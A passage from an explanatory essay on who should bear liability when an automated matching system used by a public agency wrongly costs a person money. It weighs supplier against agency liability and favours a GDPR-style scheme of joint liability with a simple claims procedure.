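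But the supplier often doesn't control what matters most. Maria's agency accepted matches at 0.72, left the score out of the handoff and gave its official 12 seconds. If the supplier had to pay for the harm from those choices, the agency would have less reason to choose a safer cutoff. Suppliers would also raise their prices or leave the market, as may have happened in Houston after the ruling on teachers' scores. Large suppliers could absorb the risk more easily than small ones, which might leave agencies even more dependent on a few companies.

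The GDPR's approach seems the most sensible. The injured person can recover everything from any party that is liable, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. Maria would normally claim from the agency, which is easy to find and unlikely to go bankrupt. The agency could recover money from the supplier if the agent performed worse than promised, but not if the agency had set the cutoff too low. Legislatures could extend this approach to financial losses from automated public decisions generally, with a simple procedure for small amounts, because a lawyer might cost Maria more than the 3,000 dollars she is trying to recover.
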